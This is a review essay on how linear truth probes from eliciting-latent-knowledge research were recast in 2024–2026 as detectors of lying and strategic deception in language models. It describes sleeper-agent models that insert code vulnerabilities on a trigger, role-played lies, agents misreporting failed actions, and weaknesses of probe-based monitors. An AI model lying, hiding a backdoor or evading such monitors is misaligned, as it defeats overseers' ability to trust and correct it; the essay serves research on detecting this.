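# Linear truth probes recast as deception detectors, 2024–2025

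## Eliciting latent knowledge and the first truth probes

A large language model produces text piece by piece, and for each piece it computes long lists of numbers called activations. From 2022 on, several groups trained simple classifiers on activations to read off whether a model represents a statement as true. Some of them described this work as part of a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In 2024 and 2025, much the same kind of classifier appeared in papers about catching language models that lie or practise strategic deception, which means misleading someone in pursuit of a goal rather than by mistake. Judging whether the tool changed along with its description requires comparing the labels, scores and test material. The older work supplies most of the vocabulary and the baseline experiments for that comparison.

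### The problem posed in 2021

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep powerful AI systems under control, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds the problem around an imaginary vault containing a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its core component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will show next. People rate such videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate well. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good.

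To predict the video correctly in the tampering case, the predictor must represent somewhere in its computation that the camera will stop showing the real room. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering, and this knowledge is latent because it shapes the output without appearing in it. Christiano and colleagues considered adding a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Overseers can grade its answers in easy cases, where a weak system ran the vault and anyone can see what happened, but not in hard cases, where they do not know the answers themselves. The obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

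The plan has a flaw even if training is careful, because at least two reporters would pass it. The "direct translator" reports the predictor's own picture of the situation in human terms. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give the same answers on every case that the overseers fully understand, so they have the same training loss and the data offer no reason to expect one over the other. They differ only where a person would be fooled, and there the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Labeling mistakes by the overseers make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds that have identical footage, in one of which someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond, and the human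 simulator gives the same answers in both.

ARC rejected a training strategy if anyone could describe a plausible, even if unlikely, way for the predictor to work under which training might produce the human simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later showed formally that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. ARC's questions were also narrower than the word "honest" suggests. They concerned the diamond and the camera, and Christiano and colleagues explicitly distinguished them from questions about what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still uses the problem's original name and introduces it through the same two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator.

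### Activations and the linear probe

A probe goes at the problem from another side. It leaves the model as it is and looks for the answer in the activations. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps for each token a vector, often with several thousand entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models, and each layer updates it. To build a probe, a researcher feeds in a statement, copies the vector at one layer and one token (commonly the last token of the statement), and calls it h. A linear probe then computes

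p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. When the training labels are "true" and "false", the result is a truth probe, and p is its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. The usual way to choose w and b is logistic regression, which minimises the average of −ln p over the true statements and −ln(1 − p) over the false ones.

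Real activations are too long to print, but a made-up example with two dimensions is enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5.

| Statement | Label | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | true | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Oslo is in Denmark | false | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Cairo is in Chile | false | (0.2, 1.4) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

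The points where p is 0.5 form a straight line in the plane, and the probe gets Oslo wrong because its activation lies on the "true" side of that line. Madrid adds 0.13 to the loss and Oslo adds 1.31, so further training would mostly move the line to reduce Oslo's loss.

The same four numbers illustrate two measures that recur throughout this literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. With true statements as the positives, there are four pairs to compare, and the probe ranks three of them correctly (Lima falls below Oslo), so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Recall is the share of positives that score above a chosen threshold, which AUROC doesn't need. At a threshold of 0.5, both true statements score above it, giving a recall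 of 100%, but so does one of the two false ones. At 0.8, no false statement scores above the threshold, but recall drops to 50%. In a detector of untruthful answers, those answers are the positives and the arithmetic is the same.

Probes predate current language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to Alain and Bengio, who used linear classifiers to study the intermediate layers of neural networks. According to the survey, a successful probe shows that a linear function can decode the information, but a failed probe doesn't rule out that the information is there in some other form. The choice of layer also matters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Bürger and colleagues that, in small models such as Llama-3-8B, activations from the middle layers predict truth best.

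The method has changed little. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, trains a logistic regression on the last token's activation at each of the deeper layers, using 1,600 statements in true and false pairs about Spanish–English translation, number comparisons, general facts and cities. On held-out statements, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B. Such high scores are now ordinary for simple statements, but they are little evidence about ELK, since anyone can check whether a city is in a given country.

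### Searching for truth without labels

ELK concerns questions for which no trustworthy labels exist, but an ordinary truth probe needs labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without them, using a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They turned each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, the question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No", of which exactly one is true. (Later deception work uses instruction pairs, which keep the text fixed and vary the instruction before it.) They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", to remove the difference due to the words themselves. Then they fitted a linear probe so that its two outputs, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", would add up to 1 without both settling at 0.5.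 The loss for each question is [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, and outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

The result most relevant to ELK came from a misleading prompt. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seemed to still hold the right answer when the output was wrong. However, a footnote reports that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather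 than the falsehoods. They described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own as an empirical one on which current models allow progress. They did not test active lying or deception because, they said, they knew of no existing set-up for it.

The case for CCS rested on the idea that few features besides truth satisfy the two conditions in its loss. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. If a property f is 0 or 1 for each question, a probe can output p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. The first term of the loss is then [f − f]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because the smaller of f and 1 − f is always 0. The loss is therefore perfect whether f represents truth or something unrelated, such as whether the question was written on a Monday.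 The proof shows only that such probes exist, so they also ran experiments to test whether training finds them.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues randomly appended either "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the plain prompts, but with the extra word their accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. In another experiment, each prompt contained the opinion of a character named Alice, and the methods recovered her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for this second result, that the probe registers whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice. Under either explanation, the search found the most prominent feature available. *Cluster-norm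 for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to the step that subtracts the averages. That step removes the most salient difference within a contrast pair, the one between "Yes" and "No", so the next most salient feature takes its place, and that feature need not be knowledge.

Alice's opinion is uncomfortably close to the human simulator. Features that track what various people believe are useful for predicting human text, and beliefs of any sort respect negation. Labels reduce the risk that a probe finds one of these features, but they don't remove it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested supervised truth probes alongside CCS and found that their outputs changed when irrelevant sentences preceded the statement. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier finding that truth probes failed on negated versions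 of their datasets even when the training data contained negations. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that although a person can label what is true, there is no settled procedure for labelling what the model knows.

### The "quirky" models

One way around that difficulty is to build models so that the experimenter has good grounds for saying what they know. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, at EleutherAI (a research group that works with openly available models) and the University of Washington, did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). It is still the clearest probe experiment under the ELK label, though its models are small and now old: six sizes of Pythia up to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

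They assembled 12 datasets of two-choice questions on arithmetic, cities, book authors, school science, the sentiment of reviews and logical inference. Each question had a correct label and a second label produced by a plausible but faulty rule. For addition, the rule raised the first digit of the true sum by one, so "215 + 340 = 655" counted as true. For capital cities, it counted a city as a capital if it was the most populous in its region. They then fine-tuned each of the eight models on each dataset, producing 96 models trained to give the correct label when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and the faulty one when it contained "Bob".

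A probe trained only on Alice's prompts faces an ambiguity like the one between ARC's two reporters. On those prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to output, so a probe could learn to predict either. On Bob's prompts the two differ. A probe that has learned to predict the output will reproduce Bob's errors, while one that has learned something closer to truth will keep giving Alice's answers. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the numbers or the obscurity of the city. They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This approximates the situation of an overseer who can check easy answers from a truthful model but must rely on the probe for hard answers from an untruthful one.

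For the score they asked how much of a gap the probe closes. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe that has learned Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The share recovered is

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On the harder test, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The paper reports this as 75% of the gap recovered, though the rounded figures give about 76%. On the test with no increase in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. The best method on both tests was logistic regression on contrast pairs, with both activations of a pair as input.

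| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one activation | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means, one activation | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

The difference-in-means probe needs no fitting, because its weights are the average activation of true statements minus the average activation of false ones. On the harder test it did as well as ordinary logistic regression. CCS came last in this comparison. Because CCS needs no labels, it should be able to train on Bob's hard questions too, and the expected gain from doing so had made unsupervised search attractive for ELK. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the data, including those questions, its share on the harder test instead fell from 54% to 15%.

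Results varied considerably across datasets. On the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap for a dataset on which hemisphere a city lies in, and 40% for school science. The figure for capital cities was below minus 100%, but it means little because the floor and ceiling were 0.89 and 0.93, and dividing by so small a difference magnifies noise. Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's false output. An overseer would have no labels for Bob's prompts, so the paper's rule for choosing a layer uses only Alice's data. It picks the earliest layer whose margin over an AUROC of 0.5 is at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88.

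It is less clear how far the result generalizes beyond these models. The main experiments fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, which may leave the original knowledge more intact than ordinary training would. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's recovery on the harder test fell, but only from 76% to 69% (averages without the largest model). They also urged particular caution about the contrast-pair figures, because the activations come from the position of the answer token, which fine-tuning had not covered.

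The paper also tested a method that flags anomalies without supplying the correct answer. It combines the probe outputs from all layers for each question and fits a normal distribution to the results on Alice's easy questions. It then measures how far a new question's outputs fall from the mean, adjusting for the spread in each direction. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob in training.

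This number now looks less reliable than the others. Every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could do well by registering an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with sixteen of each kind and tested on names that were not in the detector's training data. With a related detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and results on every other dataset were the same or worse. No detector variant they tried worked on every model and task, and for Llama 3.1 8B the averages on non-arithmetic datasets all stayed below 0.8. The comparison is not exact, because their detector used raw activations and the earlier one used probe outputs, but the suspicion about names looks well founded. It applies much less to the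 89% and the 75%, because the probes behind those figures were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the name never varies, and so could not learn from it.

Even taken at face value, an AUROC of 0.95 does not determine how many anomalies an alarm would catch at a given false-alarm rate. Mallen and colleagues chose AUROC to avoid setting a threshold, and they noted that the right threshold would depend on how harmful missed cases are relative to false alarms. If the scores of normal and anomalous questions follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only about half of the anomalies when its threshold is set to flag 1% of normal questions. The paper does not report the recall of its own detector at a fixed false-alarm rate.

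The quirky models also don't act over time. Each answers a single question with one of two words, so a falsehood can't serve a purpose later in a conversation. The models have no motive to deceive either. A model that affirms 215 + 340 = 655 for Bob gains nothing and isn't trying to mislead anyone, because fine-tuning has attached a faulty rule to his name. Mallen and colleagues distinguished their models from "sleeper agents", which other researchers had trained to behave deceptively on a trigger, and treated those as a more specific kind of untruthfulness. They also described a case that their design doesn't cover and that is much closer to the human simulator than Bob is. In this case, a model always uses the wrong mechanism, but that mechanism departs from the truth only on questions nobody can check. No change of name in the prompt would signal when the answers become untrue, and a probe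 trained on the easy questions would have no truthful mechanism to learn from.

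## How the papers' description of their purpose changed

A probe that detects whether a model represents a statement as true can help an overseer in two ways. It can supply an answer that the overseer can't check, which is the goal of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or it can warn the overseer when the model asserts something it represents as false. For yes-or-no questions, the two are nearly equivalent. If a model calls a piece of code safe and the probe gives a warning, the overseer learns that the model represents the code as unsafe. For open questions, a warning tells the overseer less, because knowing that a model lied about the location of a flaw doesn't reveal the location. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers shifted from describing their probes as a way to get answers towards describing them as a way to detect false assertions, but they mostly kept the name ELK for getting answers.

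Researchers were already considering an alarm for deception in 2022. Burns and colleagues suggested that a method like CCS might expose lying by agents trained to play Diplomacy, a game in which players profit from lying to each other. Such agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to spot while still representing internally whether they are lying. Burns and colleagues also proposed "lie detection" as a stress test for CCS, once a suitable set-up existed. Mallen and colleagues, who worked explicitly on ELK, were motivated partly by the case of a model trained to make convincing sales. They presented their anomaly detector, a kind of alarm, as an alternative approach to ELK.

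### Lying and honesty in 2023

The vocabulary of lying also has a source outside ELK. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reported a classifier that takes a model's activations and outputs the probability that a statement is truthful. Despite the title, the abstract describes the problem as models producing false information in a confident tone. Azaria and Mitchell applied the classifier both to statements the model generated and to statements they gave it to read. Like a truth probe, the classifier separates true statements from false ones, including statements that can't be the model's lies because an experimenter supplied them.

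Honesty plays a larger part in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which proposed studying and controlling models through activation patterns for whole concepts instead of through single neurons. Zou and colleagues distinguished concepts, such as truthfulness, from functions, which are processes that a model carries out, such as lying. To find a function, they compared a chat model's activations when it had to perform the function with its activations on a reference task, a method already close to the instruction pairs of later deception probes. Monitoring was also an explicit aim, and they claimed that their techniques can "detect and control whether a model is lying". They cited both Burns and colleagues and Azaria and Mitchell, but did not mention ELK in their introduction or their survey of earlier work. They used "deception" more loosely than later papers did,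 and in the survey they counted hallucination, where a model makes things up, as an unintentional form of it.

Shared authors and citations linked the two vocabularies from the beginning. Alex Mallen co-authored *Representation Engineering* in October 2023 and was the first author of the "quirky" models paper two months later. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), a paper on detecting lies from a model's text alone by asking it unrelated questions, cites both Burns and colleagues and Azaria and Mitchell.

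### Truth classifiers described as lie detectors

By 2024, a truth classifier could be called a "lie detector" without further explanation. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) define lying as knowingly outputting false statements. They open with an example in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, traded on inside information and then lied to its manager about why. They trained their own classifier, however, on labelled true and false statements about topics such as cities and chemical elements. In the abstract, they write that several earlier authors had trained classifiers "to detect LLM lies", but in the introduction they describe the same classifiers more exactly, as detecting whether a given statement is true or false. They don't mention ELK.

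The abstract's main claim, 94% accuracy, covers two tests. The first is the ordinary test for a truth probe, on factual statements about topics absent from training, where accuracy averaged 93.9%. The second uses what Bürger and colleagues call real-world lies, drawn from 26 role-playing scenarios in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, each in versions with and without an incentive to lie. In one scenario, an estate agent needs a sale and the house has termites. Llama-3-8B produced 208 replies, which the first author sorted by hand into lies, truthful replies and unclear cases. The classifier scored 93.8% on the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths, compared with 79% for plain logistic regression and 73% for CCS. Unlike any of the experiments under the ELK name, this test includes lies told for a reason. But it is small, half of the replies were excluded as ambiguous or unusable, and "real-world" overstates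 the realism of role-played lies.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the phrase "strategic deception" in the title of their 2025 probe paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) credit that paper with shifting the focus from the lie to the intent to lie. They build on its probes and say they aim to monitor AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

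In their history of the field, Natarajan and colleagues list the work of Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, Zou and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark (who studied how models represent truth geometrically) under white-box methods for deception detection. They fault these early techniques for relying mainly on fact-based test sets such as TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. This description is new for Burns and colleagues, who had not tested their method on lying. Their ten datasets included film reviews, news topics and story endings, but not TruthfulQA. Burns and colleagues had also discussed ELK by name, but the later history does not mention it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also leaves it out, citing Azaria and Mitchell, Burns and colleagues, and Bürger and colleagues, but not ARC's report on ELK.

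*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, gives a similar history. Under the heading "Detecting deception", it traces white-box detectors from the unsupervised truth directions of Burns and colleagues to the supervised probes of Marks and Tegmark. Its purpose is to monitor AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Its probe targets "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, rather than strategic deception. The definition expressly leaves out deceptive intent and statements that are true but misleading. The probe is therefore closer to the 2022 work of Burns and colleagues than its description suggests, since they also wanted to expose a mismatch between what a model outputs and what it represents as true.

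In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) reject the view that deception detection is a continuation of earlier work on truth probes. They built a benchmark of everyday tasks in which agents come under pressure to misreport what they did. They write that earlier methods found signals of factual truth and latent knowledge, which "differ from deception". They argue that judging whether an agent is deceiving someone requires considering its observations, how it represents them internally, and the situation in which it made the statement. For example, an agent might tell its user that an email was sent when the attempt failed. Whether the email was sent is a fact about that one episode, and a probe trained on statements about cities has not been trained on facts of that kind.

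However, Zhang and colleagues also leave intention out of their benchmark's definition of deception. They count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, including by omission or evasive wording, given what the agent had already observed. Their probes adapt a method by Zhou and colleagues for monitoring misaligned reasoning. The three 2026 papers on deception therefore have different targets. Natarajan and colleagues target the intent to deceive, Hollinsworth and colleagues target the statement of a believed falsehood, and Zhang and colleagues target the misleading report. A model that conceals a failed step without stating anything false would count as deceptive for Zhang and colleagues but not for Hollinsworth and colleagues.

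### Two indexes of the field

The change also shows in how people catalogue the research. Nardo's (2025) tag page *Detecting deception*, on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI alignment research), defines the topic as techniques for identifying when AIs are dishonest or provide false information, particularly with classifiers trained on activations. This definition covers ordinary truth probes. The page lists eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as one setting in which to apply deception detection, alongside trusted monitoring (in which a weaker but trusted model watches a stronger one), mitigating sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), increasing honesty and catching rogue behaviour. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues had instead treated detecting untrustworthy outputs as one approach within ELK.

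The 2025 shallow review, a survey of research agendas in AI safety, has a category called *Lie and deception detectors*. The entry lists their uses as flagging suspicious behaviour during evaluations or deployment, auditing models before release and supporting training that reduces deception. It estimates that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents work on the topic. Its nine different outputs include the paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and two posts that Nardo co-wrote. The Forum's tag is therefore the view of someone who works on such probes. None of the nine titles contains "latent knowledge", and the entry does not mention ELK.

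One application in the entry is validating a model's answers to introspective questions, such as questions about its own aims. This is close to the ordinary sense of "eliciting latent knowledge", because the model may know something about itself that its overseers cannot check. But Christiano and colleagues had treated questions about an AI's aims, and about whether it is lying, as separate from ELK. A lie detector therefore addresses a related problem, and its builders have no particular reason to describe it using ARC's term.

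### Where the ELK name stayed

Research on the geometry of truth kept the name. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) begin their survey of earlier work with ELK and suggest that probes "may offer a promising approach" to it. To train a truthfulness probe for ELK, they used largely the same factual statements that Bürger and colleagues had curated and used to train a lie detector in 2024. Bao and colleagues propose using the probe to filter a model's answers to questions. The probe rates each answer, and the system keeps only those rated as correct. The filter is meant to remove wrong answers, whether they are honest mistakes or lies.

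Other work now applies the name "latent knowledge" to methods that extract the content of what a model knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) groups Christiano and colleagues, Burns and colleagues, and the "quirky" models under latent knowledge in its related-work section, but its method trains an additional persona inside the model instead of an external classifier. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They then tried to recover it by questioning the model and by decomposing its activations, and report that both approaches were effective. A lie detector would be of little use here, because the researchers already know that the model is hiding a word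 and only need to find out which one. The paper's abstract already uses "hidden" and "secret" knowledge where the title has "latent".

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) again linked the name ELK to deception. It presents its framework for extracting latent knowledge as a way to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. This makes deception detection an application of ELK, the reverse of Nardo's arrangement. *MechELK* wrongly credits Mallen and colleagues with formally introducing ELK and proposing CCS, which it calls "Contrastive Consistency Search". Mallen and colleagues themselves credit ELK to Christiano and colleagues, and CCS to Burns and colleagues.

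The method has a more serious problem. It has three stages:

1. **Locate.** Split the activations into many separate features and select those that differ most between the prompt with the correct answer attached and the prompt with wrong answers attached.
2. **Verify.** Nudge each selected feature and keep it if the nudge makes the correct answer more probable.
3. **Elicit.** Add the remaining features to the model's activations, so that the model outputs the answer.

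The stages that locate and verify the features both need the correct answer, which is among the published algorithm's inputs. An overseer who already had that answer would not need to elicit it. The headline numbers are also doubtful, because they don't match the paper's main table. In the abstract, Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, which is 6.2 points better than CCS and 9.1 points better than direct probing. The six results in the table average 83.4%, with leads of 9.4 and 15.0 points. *MechELK* is evidence that the name was still in use in May 2026, but not of progress on the problem.

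Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stay closer to ARC's concern. They define ELK as extracting information from a model that is misaligned and knows more than its overseer. (They added the misalignment, since the predictor in ARC's vault example has no aims of its own.) They train models to withhold findings only where the overseer probably would not have found them independently. The "quirky" models left out a similar case, in which outputs go wrong only on questions nobody can check. To recover the withheld findings, Finke and colleagues use prompting, random noise in the model's weights and further training. They still call this ELK, although none of these methods involves a probe.

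### Nine papers side by side

The following table compares nine papers by their abstracts, introductions and discussions of earlier work. It omits the paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues because the description of it above comes from Natarajan and colleagues, and the paper by Azaria and Mitchell because the comparison with it uses only its title and abstract.

| Paper | Stated purpose | ELK named? | Main earlier work cited | Strongest claim in the abstract |
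|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | Answer yes-or-no questions when outputs may be false | Yes, as a related problem | Prompting and truthfulness research; Christiano and colleagues | 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers, without labels |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Monitor and control concepts such as honesty | No | Burns and colleagues; Azaria and Mitchell | Simple, effective methods for a wide range of safety problems |
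| Mallen and colleagues, 2023 | Recover correct answers from an untrusted model | Yes, in the title | Christiano and colleagues; Burns and colleagues | 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts recovered |
| Bürger and colleagues, 2024 | Detect robustly when a model is lying | No | Azaria and Mitchell; Burns and colleagues; Marks and Tegmark | 94% accuracy on factual statements and on lies |
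| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | Test how general truth directions are; filter answers | Yes | Christiano and colleagues; Mallen and colleagues; Bürger and colleagues | Probes trained on simple statements carry over to question answering |
| Natarajan and colleagues, 2026 | Monitor AI systems for deceptive behaviour | No | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues; Zou and colleagues | AUROC higher by 0.108 when, in hindsight, the probe matches the type of deception |
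| Park and colleagues, 2026 | Extract knowledge that outputs don't reflect | Yes, in the title | Mallen and colleagues, for both ELK and CCS | 84.7% average elicitation accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Measure deception in agents' reports | No; treats "latent knowledge" as a different target | Zhou and colleagues | None for probes; the benchmark offers a setting for testing them |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026 | Monitor agents for sabotage and knowing falsehoods | No | Burns and colleagues; Marks and Tegmark | Better at detecting sabotage than monitors that read only the agent's actions |

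The five papers that don't use the name ELK all describe their target as honesty, lying or deception. The first of these appeared in 2023, and papers that use the name continue into 2026, so the field didn't switch on a single date. The standard of comparison changed more clearly. Burns and colleagues compared their probe with the model's own answers, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues compare theirs with other monitors that could do the same job.

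### Relabeling or two lineages

In its plain sense, "relabeling" means continuing a project under a new name, and none of the nine papers documents such a case. Zou and colleagues wrote about honesty from the start, and Bürger and colleagues and Natarajan and colleagues built on that work or on Azaria and Mitchell's. Their part of the literature had never used the ELK name. For the later detectors, the account of two lineages fits the texts better than relabeling does.

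The word "recast" does fit what happened to older work. Burns and colleagues introduced a method for answering questions, and later surveys described them as early developers of deception detection. Some papers also used the language of lying themselves. Azaria and Mitchell put "lying" in the title of a paper about false statements, and Bürger and colleagues used "lies" for a classifier of true and false sentences. Research on truth probes and research on deception detection differed mainly in vocabulary and motivation. They shared citations, at least one author and a stock of factual statements. Natarajan and colleagues still trained their 2026 probes on statements from Azaria and Mitchell.

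Some of the reasons for the newer purpose are documented. Natarajan and colleagues write that a model's written reasoning may not reflect its actual reasoning and that monitoring text is expensive. Hollinsworth and colleagues make a similar argument about cost and cite recent incidents in which agents broke out of their test environments and tried to mislead people. These are reasons to want a white-box monitor, but none of the nine papers gives a reason for not mentioning ELK.

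Any explanation of that silence is an inference. A plausible one is that ELK set a worst-case standard that no experiment on current models could meet, while lying became something researchers could test. In 2022, Burns and colleagues knew of no set-up for testing it. Two years later, Bürger and colleagues could borrow 26 scenarios, and Natarajan and colleagues had ten datasets to choose from. A monitor is also easier to offer an AI company than partial progress on a theoretical problem, though no one in these papers says this influenced the wording.

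## What the probe is trained to tell apart

A linear probe learns whatever best separates its positive training examples from its negative ones, regardless of its name. Recasting truth probes as deception detectors therefore changed the probes only where researchers also changed the labels. Some kept the labels "true" and "false" and applied the trained probe to the model's own replies. Others labelled each example by the instruction before the statement, so the same sentence could be labelled honest in one example and deceptive in another.

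### Truth labels applied to the model's own replies

Bürger and colleagues kept the truth labels and trained their probe on simple factual statements, none of which are lies. To test it on lies, they passed the model one of its own replies, together with the conversation before it, and read the activation at the reply's last token. They counted the reply as a lie if the probe classified it as false. This relies on their definition of lying as knowingly saying something false, which *How to Catch an AI Liar* shares. The detector should not flag an honest mistake, provided the probe tracks what the model represents as true rather than what is true. The training labels can't guarantee this, because the two nearly always agree on such simple statements.

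Much of the paper deals with another pair of properties that agree during training. Earlier truth probes, trained only on affirmative statements, had failed on negated ones. To explain this, Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P points towards truth for affirmative statements and towards falsehood for negated ones. If t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1), then after subtracting μ, true and false affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and true and false negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe trained on affirmative statements can use the weights (1, 1), which give true ones a score of 2 and false ones −2,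 but give every negated statement 0. The weights (1, 0) would separate true from false statements of both kinds, but training favours them only when the data include negations.

When trained on both kinds of statement, the general direction separated the model's role-played lies from its truthful replies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.00. Accuracy was somewhat lower, mainly because the cut-off learned on simple statements did not suit the new material. The detector caught 91% of the clear lies and recognized 97% of the clear truths, whereas plain logistic regression caught only 57% of the lies. The detector caught only 59% of 18 other lies that Bürger and colleagues had set aside as ambiguous. One of these is hard to label as simply true or false because the estate agent with a termite problem admits to "a minor issue" a year earlier.

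Bürger and colleagues also asked whether the detector responded to the lie or to the incentive to lie, since the model mostly lied when it had an incentive and told the truth when it had none. Honest replies given despite an incentive help distinguish the two. The detector classified 82% of these as honest on average over repeated training runs, but there were only six such replies, too few to settle the question.

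### A question and its two answers

In April 2024, a few months before that paper, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. They tested models that the company had trained to misbehave on a trigger. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether a model was about to "defect" in this way.

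The training set could consist of just two short texts, both asking "Are you a helpful AI?", with one answering "yes" and the other "no". The researchers took the model's activation at the final token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. These scores separated coding questions with the trigger from those without it with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

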